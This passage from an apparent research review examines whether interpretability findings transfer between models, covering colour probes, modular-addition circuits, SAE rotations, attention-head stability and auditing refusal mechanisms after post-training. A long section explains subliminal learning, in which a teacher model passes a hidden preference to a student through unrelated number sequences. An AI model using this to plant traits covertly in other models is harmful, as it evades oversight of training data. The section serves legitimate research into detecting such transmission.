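On this view, a model has to represent whatever information reduces its loss and can drop the rest, so a finding should transfer only if the second model also needed that information to reduce its loss. Even then, the two models may compute with the information differently. The universality view, by contrast, holds that the form of the loss matters little, provided the loss is demanding enough.

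### What each loss requires of a red car

Suppose a researcher tries to use a probe to read the colour of a red car from the final activations of three image models, one trained with labels, one with contrastive learning and one with reconstruction. Cars come in many colours, so the probe can't infer the colour from the car's shape.

Label training rewards the model for answering "car". As in the classifiers described earlier, the loss depends on the final activations only through their dot products with one vector per label. If the activations have more entries than there are labels, some direction is perpendicular to all of these vectors, and the model can record the car's colour along it or leave it out without affecting the loss. The car label alone therefore doesn't determine whether a colour probe will succeed, though a model that needs colour to tell lemons from limes may record it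 for cars too.

The contrastive model learns to match two copies of the photograph after a random change to the colours of each. Describe a copy by its shape $s$ and its hue $h$. In the extreme case, every copy gets a fresh hue that has nothing to do with the original. The dot product of an ideal contrastive learner equals the pointwise mutual information of the two copies plus a constant (see above), which here is

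$$\log\frac{P(s_a,s_b)\,P(h_a)\,P(h_b)}{P(s_a)P(h_a)\,P(s_b)P(h_b)}+c=\log\frac{P(s_a,s_b)}{P(s_a)\,P(s_b)}+c .$$

When a model is trained to match recoloured copies of the same image, strong colour changes make hue useless for matching. If a red copy and a blue copy of the same car end up with the same vector, no probe can tell them apart. With milder changes, a reddish copy still tends to have a reddish partner, so hue helps somewhat with matching. Colour should therefore become harder to read from the vectors as the changes get stronger.

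Pixel reconstruction has the opposite effect. The model receives some patches of the photograph and predicts the hidden ones. Suppose the redness of a hidden patch has variance 1 across cars and a correlation of 0.9 with the redness of a visible patch. A model that ignores colour can only predict the average, for a mean squared error of 1, while a model that uses the visible patch can reduce the error to $1-0.9^2=0.19$. The encoder has to pass colour on because the decoder receives only the encoder's output. A colour probe should succeed, although the loss doesn't guarantee that a linear one will, since the decoder has several layers and could recover colour from a nonlinear encoding.

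Discarded information is a more serious obstacle to transfer than mismatched coordinates. If the contrastive model gives two photographs that differ in colour the same vector, any function of that vector gives the same output for both. A colour probe from the reconstruction model could not distinguish them, even with a map fitted between the two models, and neither could a new probe trained on the contrastive model.

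### Measurements of colour

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the contrastive result. It divides the factors behind an image into those the random changes leave alone and those the changes may alter. Under assumptions that include a smooth, invertible process for turning factors into images, training recovers the unaltered factors and drops the others. It recovers them only up to an invertible map that may be nonlinear, so two models could keep the same information in forms that no linear map relates.

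The most direct test varies only the strength of the colour changes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, using SimSiam, a method related to contrastive training that pulls matching copies together but doesn't use unrelated pairs. As the changes got stronger, the activations held less information about an image's colour histogram, and accuracy at recognising flowers and food fell. They then added a loss that trains the model to predict how the two copies differ in colour and cropping. Accuracy rose from 59.2% to 72.2% on flowers and from 34.0% to 41.6% on food, but only from 82.4% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday objects and animals. Some of the gain may come from predicting the cropping differences.

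The same addition also helped a larger, label-trained network on flowers, raising accuracy from 76.1% to 78.2%. Lee and colleagues explain that label training with colour changes also pushes the network to discard colour information, because every recoloured copy keeps its label. This complicates any comparison between objectives, since the colour changes may matter as much as the loss and the two go together in practice. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) reports that stronger colour changes substantially improve contrastive models but don't help label-trained ones and can even harm them.

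In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared eleven vision transformers trained with different objectives. They showed each model 330 colours on shaded spheres and tested whether it placed colours close together when people's categories for them overlap. The rank correlation was 0.67 for both models trained by masked reconstruction and at most 0.58 for the others. After a correction for ordinary colour distance, the correlations were about 0.46 and at most 0.28. All the models had this structure in their early layers, but all except the reconstruction models lost some of it towards the output.

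The results on photographs were closer to the red car example. Probes predicted the colour of the main object best in models trained on images with captions, and the colour of the background best in the reconstruction models. Accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background in the caption-trained models, and 0 to 2 points higher in the reconstruction models. This fits the argument from the loss if captions mention the colours of objects more often than those of backgrounds, but it also means that reconstruction isn't the best objective for every colour probe. The models also differ in data, size and training recipe, so Igali and Shamoi report an association without attributing it to the objective alone.

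These results don't show the complete loss of colour that the extreme case predicts, and some evidence goes against it. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) concludes that contrastive representations depend on colour more than label-trained ones do. One likely reason is that the usual colour changes are too mild to remove it. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that researchers could make a model ignore colour by converting every image to greyscale, but they don't because many tasks need colour. Another likely reason is that contrastive losses usually apply to the output of a small extra network, which researchers discard after training, so the layers below it may keep more colour information. When *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) reconstructed images from a contrastive network's activations, the colours faded gradually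 with depth.

A colour probe can also be accurate without detecting the colour in the image. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that probes could read an object's usual colour from greyscale photographs, even for kinds of object absent from their training data. A probe that outputs "red" for a fire engine may therefore be detecting the fire engine rather than its colour. Researchers can rule this out by using recoloured objects, or objects like cars that have no usual colour.

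*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) argues that reconstruction also has a weakness, because it favours whatever explains most of the variation in the pixels, which may not be what matters for meaning. In a photo of a car, the paint covers many pixels and the badge only a few, so a model could reproduce the paint well and still be poor at telling makes apart.

### Two ways to add on a circle

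The other main argument for this view is that good performance doesn't determine which algorithm a model learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. A 12-hour clock works the same way, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock.

Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found networks that solve this task with what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The network places each number $t$ on a circle at $(\cos wt,\sin wt)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. It then multiplies coordinates to add the angles, using identities such as

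$$\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb=\cos w(a+b),$$

and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

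$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

It lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and the network then doubles that angle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15°, and doubling gives 30° again. The score for $c$ is now

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is the centre and has no angle to double. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $w$. One network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

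This factor lets researchers tell the algorithms apart. The score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs in a Pizza network, but not in an ideal Clock network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed, uniform attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

Whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended on its architecture. Clock requires the network to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, whereas Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU layers. When Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of uniform and learned attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Both kinds of network got every validation example right, so no accuracy test would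 have revealed the difference. Because the loss was the same throughout, the experiment shows that a task and a loss do not always determine the algorithm, but it does not show that changing the loss would change the algorithm.

### The same algorithm with different parts

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) found that random starting weights can also affect the mechanism in a larger family of tasks. The networks received two operations, $a$ and $b$, from a mathematical group and had to name the single operation $ab$ that has the same effect as the two combined. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects.

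They proposed that the networks convert each operation $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, so that multiplying the matrices combines the operations. The score for a candidate $c$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$. If $c=ab$, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Most groups have several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations. For reorderings of five objects, one set encodes only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps, and another consists of 4×4 matrices.

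Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order, even when only the seed changed. Across 50 seeds on the five-object task, most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. They call this weak universality, meaning that the general principles recur but the particular features and circuits are partly arbitrary.

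Other researchers dispute which algorithm the networks learn. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that similar networks sort operations into subsets, such as all the reorderings that move the first object to third place. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts describe real but incomplete properties of the same neurons. They combined the accounts and wrote programs that use an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. The combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the subset account alone gave no guarantee for any of them.

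So part of the apparent variety came from how researchers described the networks, but part of it was real. On inspection, many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the combined account. Wu and colleagues also took the causal interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the subset account and repeated them on a network where that account could not be true. They got results in the same direction, so an explanation can pass causal tests on a model and still be wrong about it.

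Clock and Pizza may also be two ways to carry out the same abstract algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the paper's account, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines these sets. The sets are only approximate, because 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors.

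In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that the Clock algorithm doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and found the same disc-shaped pattern in the layer after attention. In each network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the group of neurons they examined. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. A network that joins its two inputs end to end instead of adding them had a torus, but the disc is a linear projection of that torus.

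These replies weaken the claim that networks solve the task in unrelated ways. But they are of limited help to an auditor, because networks that share a plan can still use different circles. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed relied on three circles, with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. An intervention on those three would miss the mechanism in a network that used others, so the circuit doesn't transfer directly even though the plan recurs.

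### Why post-training is the main worry

Many people who hold this view expect the largest failures of transfer after post-training. In pre-training, a refusal is just more text to predict. Post-training changes the weights to alter what the model refuses, how honestly it answers and how far it goes to finish a task. The two objectives therefore differ most on behaviours that auditors look for, and for which they especially need findings to hold.

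Both arguments apply to preference training, which scores only the response. If the judges can't tell a true answer from a plausible false one, both earn the same score, and the loss doesn't require the model to use its representation of truth when it answers. Several mechanisms can also earn the same score. A model might refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful, or because the request contains the word "bomb". The two mechanisms give the same responses to most training prompts but different ones to a question about bath bombs. Finding out whether different training methods produce different refusal mechanisms requires measurement.

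The usual reply is that post-training is brief compared with pre-training. The model already has features for concepts such as harm and truth, and post-training may change its behaviour most easily by connecting those features to its responses differently. RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits change, but it applies to the output probabilities, so it constrains behaviour more directly than mechanism. The reply is also weaker for models whose developers use much of their computing power for reinforcement learning.

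If the reply is right, probes and dictionaries from a base model should keep working on its chat version with little or no refitting, and training should mainly change how strongly existing features affect the output. Chat models made from the same base model by different methods should also remain nearly interchangeable. If the objective shapes the mechanism, probes for grammar or geography should keep working, while probes for refusal or honesty should become less accurate. Models trained by different methods should also differ more than models from repeated runs of the same method, and the differences should grow with the amount of post-training.

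Probe accuracy alone isn't enough to show which of these predictions is right, because a probe may still detect harmful requests in a model whose refusals no longer depend on that direction.

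## The view that transfer depends on common ancestry

A third view is that transfer depends more on shared weights than on a shared objective. If so, a finding should transfer from a base model to a chat model that inherits its weights, even though their objectives usually differ. The same finding may fail to transfer between unrelated models with identical objectives, such as two base models from different companies, which usually share an objective but no weights.

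This view combines several results about dictionaries, attention heads and how traits pass from one model to another. Researchers reported these results for other reasons, and no school defends the view under one name.

### How the starting weights fix the directions

The components of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each component reads from and adds to. Suppose a component reads the vector $h$ through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and adds its result through $W_{\text{out}}$. Choose any rotation $Q$ and replace $h$ with $Qh$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. Then

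$$(W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top})(Qh)=W_{\text{in}}h,$$

so the component receives the same input as before, and what it adds to the stream is rotated like everything else there. If the first and last layers change to match, the model makes exactly the same predictions. It still has all its features, but a feature that used to lie along $v$ now lies along $Qv$. (The normalisation steps between layers don't prevent this if they only rescale the vector and the neighbouring weights absorb their learned gains.)

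The loss is the same for every rotation of a model's representation space, so the random starting weights decide the orientation. Training then tends not to rotate the whole space, because the gradient has no component in that direction. This is only approximately true in practice, since common optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately. Still, a model that starts from existing weights begins with the old directions whatever its new objective, while a model that starts from new random weights gets new directions even if its objective is the same.

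### Nine runs of one model

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* tested this on nine Pythia-70m models that differ in random seed. It trained an SAE on one model's activations at each of seven points in the network, then applied the SAEs directly to the other models. Explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. It was negative at every point from the output of the third layer onwards.

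The study then fitted a rotation $R$ for each pair of models, which raised the scores of the same dictionaries to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations themselves looked random. For a rotation in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so with $d=512$ the distance from the identity should be about $\sqrt{1024}=32$. The measured average was 31.99.

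All nine models had the same architecture and objective, so a change of random seed was enough to make direct transfer fail. If a dictionary fails when moved from a next-word predictor to a separately trained masked diffusion model, that failure is therefore no evidence about the effect of the objective.

The recovery after rotation overstates how well individual features match. In a much smaller model from the same study, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if its individual features don't match anything. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same words in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation on this test rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, depending on the point in the network. Rotation therefore recovers only part of the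 correspondence between features, so an auditor couldn't assume that a particular feature keeps its meaning.

One result doesn't fit the rotation account. Separately trained dictionaries for two of the Pythia models had very similar directions, with an average best-match cosine above 0.9 at most points. If the two spaces differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions should have a cosine below 0.2. This may be because the dictionaries started from the same random weights and many of their directions barely moved during training. In any case, a high cosine between dictionaries isn't evidence that either will work on the other model.

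Steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers also behaved differently in the other models. When they were moved without a rotation, they changed the second model's predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the first model's. This measures only the size of the change, not whether it was the intended one, and the study didn't test whether rotating the vectors first would restore their normal effect. Chen, Merullo and colleagues did move steering vectors successfully using fitted affine maps (see above).

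Common ancestry doesn't guarantee direct transfer either. A dictionary moved directly between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia run scored −0.86, though it scored 0.73 after a fitted rotation. The author's companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, calls this result the most doubtful part of the work because it rests on one pair of checkpoints at one layer. In the smaller model, dictionaries moved directly across the second half of training still scored 0.90 to 0.95. The amount of training separating two models may therefore matter as much as whether they share an ancestor.

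### Attention heads in retrained models

A rotation of the residual stream can't explain differences in attention patterns. These patterns record how much each position in a text attends to each earlier position. The positions are the same for every model, so researchers can compare the patterns without fitting a map between models.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (ICML 2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues measured how consistently attention heads recur when 26 small GPT-style designs are retrained with only the random seed changed. They trained the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models 50 times each and the 12-layer models 5 times each. For every head in one model, they found the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts, then averaged this similarity over the retrained models. In an 8-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in layer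 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Letting a head match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the poorly matched heads hadn't simply moved to another layer.

The method may account for part of this dip. Within a single model, heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, which makes a close match easy to find, whereas heads in the middle layers are more distinct. But interpretability researchers often look for circuits in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues found some evidence that unstable heads matter more to a model's predictions in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy.

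Weight decay made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text, so models that perform about equally well can differ in how well their circuits recur. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, as measured by CKA. This fits the Pythia result, since CKA ignores rotations, and suggests that retrained models can build similar overall representations with somewhat different heads.

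### Differences between model families

Circuits for comparing two numbers seem to be similar within a model family but differ between families. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, an ACL student workshop paper, intervened on models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Across the sizes and designs of the Qwen family, a few attention heads wrote the relevant signal. In other families, which could also do the task, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

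This evidence for ancestry is weaker than it looks, because models of different sizes have weight matrices of different shapes and can't simply start from the same weights. The Qwen models may resemble one another because they share training data and methods, or because some of them learned from the outputs of others. The term "family" covers all of these relationships, only some of which are ancestry in the strict sense.

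Probes for moral reasoning show that even the best layer to probe can differ between model families. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict which ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, a model was drawing on at each step of its reasoning. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B, so a probe moved between them at matching depth would miss the target's best layer. Steering strengthened the link between accuracy and consistent use of one theory in Qwen, but removed that link in Llama. The two models differ in data, design and post-training as well as in ancestry, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the different results.

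### Subliminal learning

The most striking evidence for the ancestry view comes from training rather than from probes or circuits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard responses that contain anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal.

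*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. After fine-tuning, the student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% before fine-tuning and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about a single step of training. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that the teacher and student both start from. The teacher takes a small step $\delta$ that reduces the loss on its own task, such as expressing a love of cats. On any input $x$, its outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The student then takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning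 rate $\eta$, this step is

$$\Delta=\eta J^{\top}J\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's step $\delta$, which points down the slope of the teacher's loss. A small enough step by the student therefore also reduces that loss or, at worst, leaves it unchanged to first order. The argument holds even if $x$ has no connection with cats.

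If the student starts from different weights, where the matrix of derivatives is $K$, the teacher's new trait contributes $\eta K^{\top}J\delta$ to the student's step. The dot product of this with $\delta$ is $\eta(K\delta)\cdot(J\delta)$, which can be negative, so the guarantee no longer holds. The student's step also includes corrections for every other difference between its outputs and the teacher's, including those that existed before the teacher acquired the trait.

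Li and colleagues tested the role of the starting weights with small networks that classify handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits, and the student learned only to match extra teacher outputs, unrelated to the digit labels, on images of random noise. The student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly when it shared the teacher's starting weights, but only 9.52%, about chance, when it did not. The student's movement towards the digit task was weak and noisy, but it stayed positive on average and accumulated over many steps.

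*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) derives the same requirement from a different argument. It models the teacher as a nearly random function that turns a preference into a slight change in the numbers the teacher produces. A student can recover the preference from that change only if it contains the same function.

This matters for interpretability because traits seem to have model-specific directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracted steering directions for ten traits and tested whether adding one to a model helped it predict text written under the influence of that trait. The directions helped most reliably when the same model had written the text. Part of each direction therefore depends on the particular model, and a researcher would expect to lose that part when moving the direction to another model.

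### Exceptions to the shared start

Shared weights aren't sufficient for subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it named them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

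Shared weights are not strictly necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights and the pre-training data separately. They changed the order of the data for Pythia-160M and the collection of texts for OLMo-1B. They detected some transfer in every condition, including between the two families. They also found it when training all of a model's weights with a simpler optimiser, an exception to the result of Nief and colleagues. The table gives the median gain in the student's probability of naming the animal, in percentage points over a matched control. It counts only students that beat every control, and the brackets show their share of all students.

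| Teacher and student share | Pythia-160M | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 35.3 (97%) | 9.6 (86%) |
| Starting weights, but not data | 6.0 (47%) | 2.1 (37%) |
| Data, but not starting weights | 1.9 (16%) | 3.4 (48%) |
| Neither | 0.8 (19%) | 2.5 (37%) |

The same trained model gives by far the strongest result in both columns. Shared starting weights alone helped in Pythia but gave no advantage over shared data in OLMo. Transfer therefore seems to depend on sharing a trained model, not just random starting weights. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long fine-tuning that damaged the student's ability to predict text, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

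Some transfer between unrelated models may use signals that don't depend on shared weights. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, this preserved 40 to 92% of the effect within the same model. When students learned from the teacher's full output probabilities instead of its numbers, sharing the teacher's base model gave them no consistent advantage, but those probabilities included the ones for animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but almost none of it remained when the researchers removed animal names from the loss.

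*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. This suggests that common ancestry makes this kind of transfer much stronger but isn't strictly required, contrary to what early results indicated.

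### Varying objective and ancestry independently

The three views make different predictions about what happens when a researcher uses a fitted map to transfer a finding from one model to another. If findings carry over generally, neither objective nor ancestry should matter much once the map has accounted for differences in coordinates. If the objective shapes the mechanism, two models with the same objective should agree better than two with different objectives, whether or not they share weights. This gap should be largest for information that only one of the losses requires.

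In the weak form of the ancestry view, ancestry determines only the orientation of the space, so fitting a rotation removes the advantage that related models have in direct transfer. In the strong form, ancestry also affects which features and heads a model develops, so some of the advantage remains after the rotation. The modest correlations between individual Pythia features and the differences between retrained attention heads favour the strong form, although imperfect dictionaries could partly explain why the correlations are modest.

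Existing comparisons rarely separate the effect of training objective from that of common ancestry. A base model and its chat version differ in objective but share an ancestor, while LLaDA and LLaMA3 differ in both. The Pythia runs differ only in ancestry, but researchers have studied them with different methods and at different sizes.

A decisive experiment would pre-train two models, A and B, on next-word prediction, using the same data and architecture but separate random starts. Researchers would then make two copies of each model and continue training one on next-word prediction and the other on a different objective, such as filling in masks or preference training. The copies that keep the original objective are essential controls, because a model's directions can drift during further training even if the objective stays the same. Researchers would also vary the length of the continued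 training and repeat the experiment with more pairs of models. They would then test direct transfer, transfer through a fitted map, and recurrence for every combination of models, using interventions as well as probe accuracy.

They would also have to verify the ancestry. Tang and colleagues found that three public Pythia models, released as having different starting weights, had all trained from the same ones. They also retrained Pythia-160M on different hardware, using its original starting weights and data order. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders, probably because small numerical differences had accumulated during training. Branching from a late checkpoint, as in the design above, avoids most of this problem.

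If a probe trained on A's next-word copy worked on A's other copy but did poorly on B's next-word copy, even through a fitted map, ancestry would matter more than the objective for that finding. The opposite result would mean that the objective matters more.

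## Vision models trained with labels, contrast and masking

Image models allow a better test of the three views than language models do, because researchers have trained the same few architectures with labels, contrastive losses and masked reconstruction, often on the same photographs. Most of these models also started from separate random weights, so similarities between them rarely come from shared starting weights.

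### Labels and contrast

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, trained six ResNet-50 convolutional networks on the small images in CIFAR-10, three with labels and three with SimCLR, a contrastive method. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to a running representation, much like a transformer's residual stream. Grigg and colleagues used CKA to compare both the running representations and the blocks' outputs between the two kinds of network. The running representations were similar at matching depths through most of the network, then diverged quickly in the last few layers. The blocks' outputs were similar only in the earliest layers, where both kinds of network probably detect simple features such as edges.

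A probe usually reads the running total of the blocks' outputs, while a circuit describes what particular components add to that total. On this evidence, a probe from the middle of one network has a fair chance of working in the other through a fitted map, but a description of what one block does is much less likely to transfer. CKA can't show whether the two networks compute different things or divide the same computation differently among their blocks.

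The last layers of each network are specialized for its own training loss. Grigg and colleagues made two randomly altered copies of every test image and compared the activations for the two sets. In the SimCLR networks, the two sets of activations became more similar with depth, as the loss requires. In the label-trained networks, they became less similar until the final group of layers, even though the alterations were milder. Yet in both kinds of network, the activations moved steadily closer to the class labels, although SimCLR trains without labels. Contrastive training therefore also produced class features, but label training didn't make the activations as insensitive to alterations.

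*Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (Gwilliam and Shrivastava, 2022) extended the comparison to six self-supervised methods, which need no labels, and to ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. All the ResNet-50 networks were fairly similar until the last block. There, the label-trained network was closer to the DeepCluster network than some self-supervised networks, such as MoCo and Barlow Twins, were to each other. This may be because DeepCluster sorts images into clusters and trains the network to predict each image's cluster, using the same loss that label training applies to human labels. What the loss rewards seems to matter more than whether a person supplied the labels.

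Training settings other than the loss also mattered. SwAV, another clustering method, resembled DeepCluster trained with the same batch size and cropping more than it resembled SwAV trained with smaller batches. But training SimCLR for longer changed its representations comparatively little. Differences between published models with different losses may therefore come partly from other training settings.

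Gwilliam and Shrivastava also expect the self-supervised networks to do worse where colour is critical, as with birds, because they are indifferent to it. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified 43% of North American birds correctly from the label-trained network's activations and at most 22% from the others. But on flowers, the best self-supervised network scored 86% and the label-trained one 78%. Colour also helps to identify flowers, so indifference to colour can't fully explain the result for birds.

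### Separating the loss from the masking

None of those networks learned by masked reconstruction. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compares three vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, of the same size and all trained on ImageNet. Two of them, DINO and MoCo-v3, used joint-embedding losses, which train a model to give matching vectors to two altered views of an image. SimCLR and SimSiam also use such losses. The third, a masked autoencoder (MAE), learned by reconstructing the pixels of masked patches.

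DINO and MoCo-v3 had very similar representations except in their final three blocks, while the MAE differed from both. The first quarter of the MAE's layers resembled the first half of theirs. The MAE differed most from them in the attention and normalisation layers and less in the fully connected ones. Shekhar and colleagues also found that a convolutional network and a transformer that both used joint embedding were more alike than two transformers with different losses. When both used reconstruction instead, layers at similar depths in the convolutional network and the transformer were only about as alike as those in two transformers with different losses.

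An MAE differs from DINO in at least two ways that could make its representations unusual: it receives incomplete images, and it is trained to predict pixels. To separate these, Shekhar and colleagues used a masked siamese network, which receives images with missing patches but is trained like DINO to match the vector for another view of the image, without reconstructing pixels. Its activations and behaviour resembled those of DINO and MoCo-v3 rather than the MAE, which suggests that masking alone doesn't explain the difference.

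This is good evidence that masking alone doesn't produce MAE-like representations. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss, because using a joint-embedding loss also involves choosing the views, the altered versions of each image that the model learns to match. DINO and MoCo-v3 trained on images with random flips, blur and colour changes, while the MAE's images were only randomly cropped, apart from masking. Training an MAE on images altered in the same way as DINO's would show how much the alterations matter when the loss doesn't reward the model for ignoring them.

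Shekhar and colleagues trained a generator to produce images from each model's final activations. Images generated from the same activations differ only in details that the activations don't record. Objects generated from DINO's and MoCo-v3's activations faced either way, while those generated from the MAE's always faced the same way as in the original photograph. A probe for which way an animal is facing should therefore work on the MAE's final layer and do poorly on the other two, and a fitted map wouldn't help.

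The models also store information in different layers. A linear probe on the final layer classified 77.8% of ImageNet images correctly with DINO, 76.3% with MoCo-v3 and 67.7% with the MAE. When the probe could also use all the earlier layers, accuracy rose to 70.1% for the MAE but fell slightly for the other two. An auditor who knew only joint-embedding models might examine only the final layer of an MAE and underestimate what the model represents. In object detection with frozen features, however, the MAE's final layer beat MoCo-v3 on small objects, with an average precision of 18.7 against 15.5, and was about level on large ones.

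### An MAE that learns labels

Fine-tuning can test the ancestry view, because a fine-tuned MAE starts from the original MAE's weights, not MoCo-v3's. When Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned the MAE on ImageNet labels, its representations became highly similar to those of the pre-trained MoCo-v3. The attention and normalisation layers, which had differed most, became the most similar. Images generated from the final activations no longer preserved the direction an object faced, and giving the category probe activations from earlier layers no longer improved its accuracy.

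The new objective affected these properties more than the model's earlier training did. However, the new training was substantial, with 100 passes through the images after 800 in pre-training. The result also isn't evidence for or against direct transfer. CKA ignores rotations, so the fine-tuned model could have kept many of its old directions while changing which images lie close together.

### What "consistency" measures

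The broadest comparison covers 64 vision models and 23 datasets. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked whether a similarity score measured on one set of images says anything about another set. For a dataset $A$, they computed the CKA of every pair of models and listed the scores in a vector $s_A$. With all 64 models, this vector has 2,016 entries. They did the same for a dataset $B$ and defined consistency as the Pearson correlation

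$$\rho(s_A,s_B).$$

Averaged over all pairs of datasets, the correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

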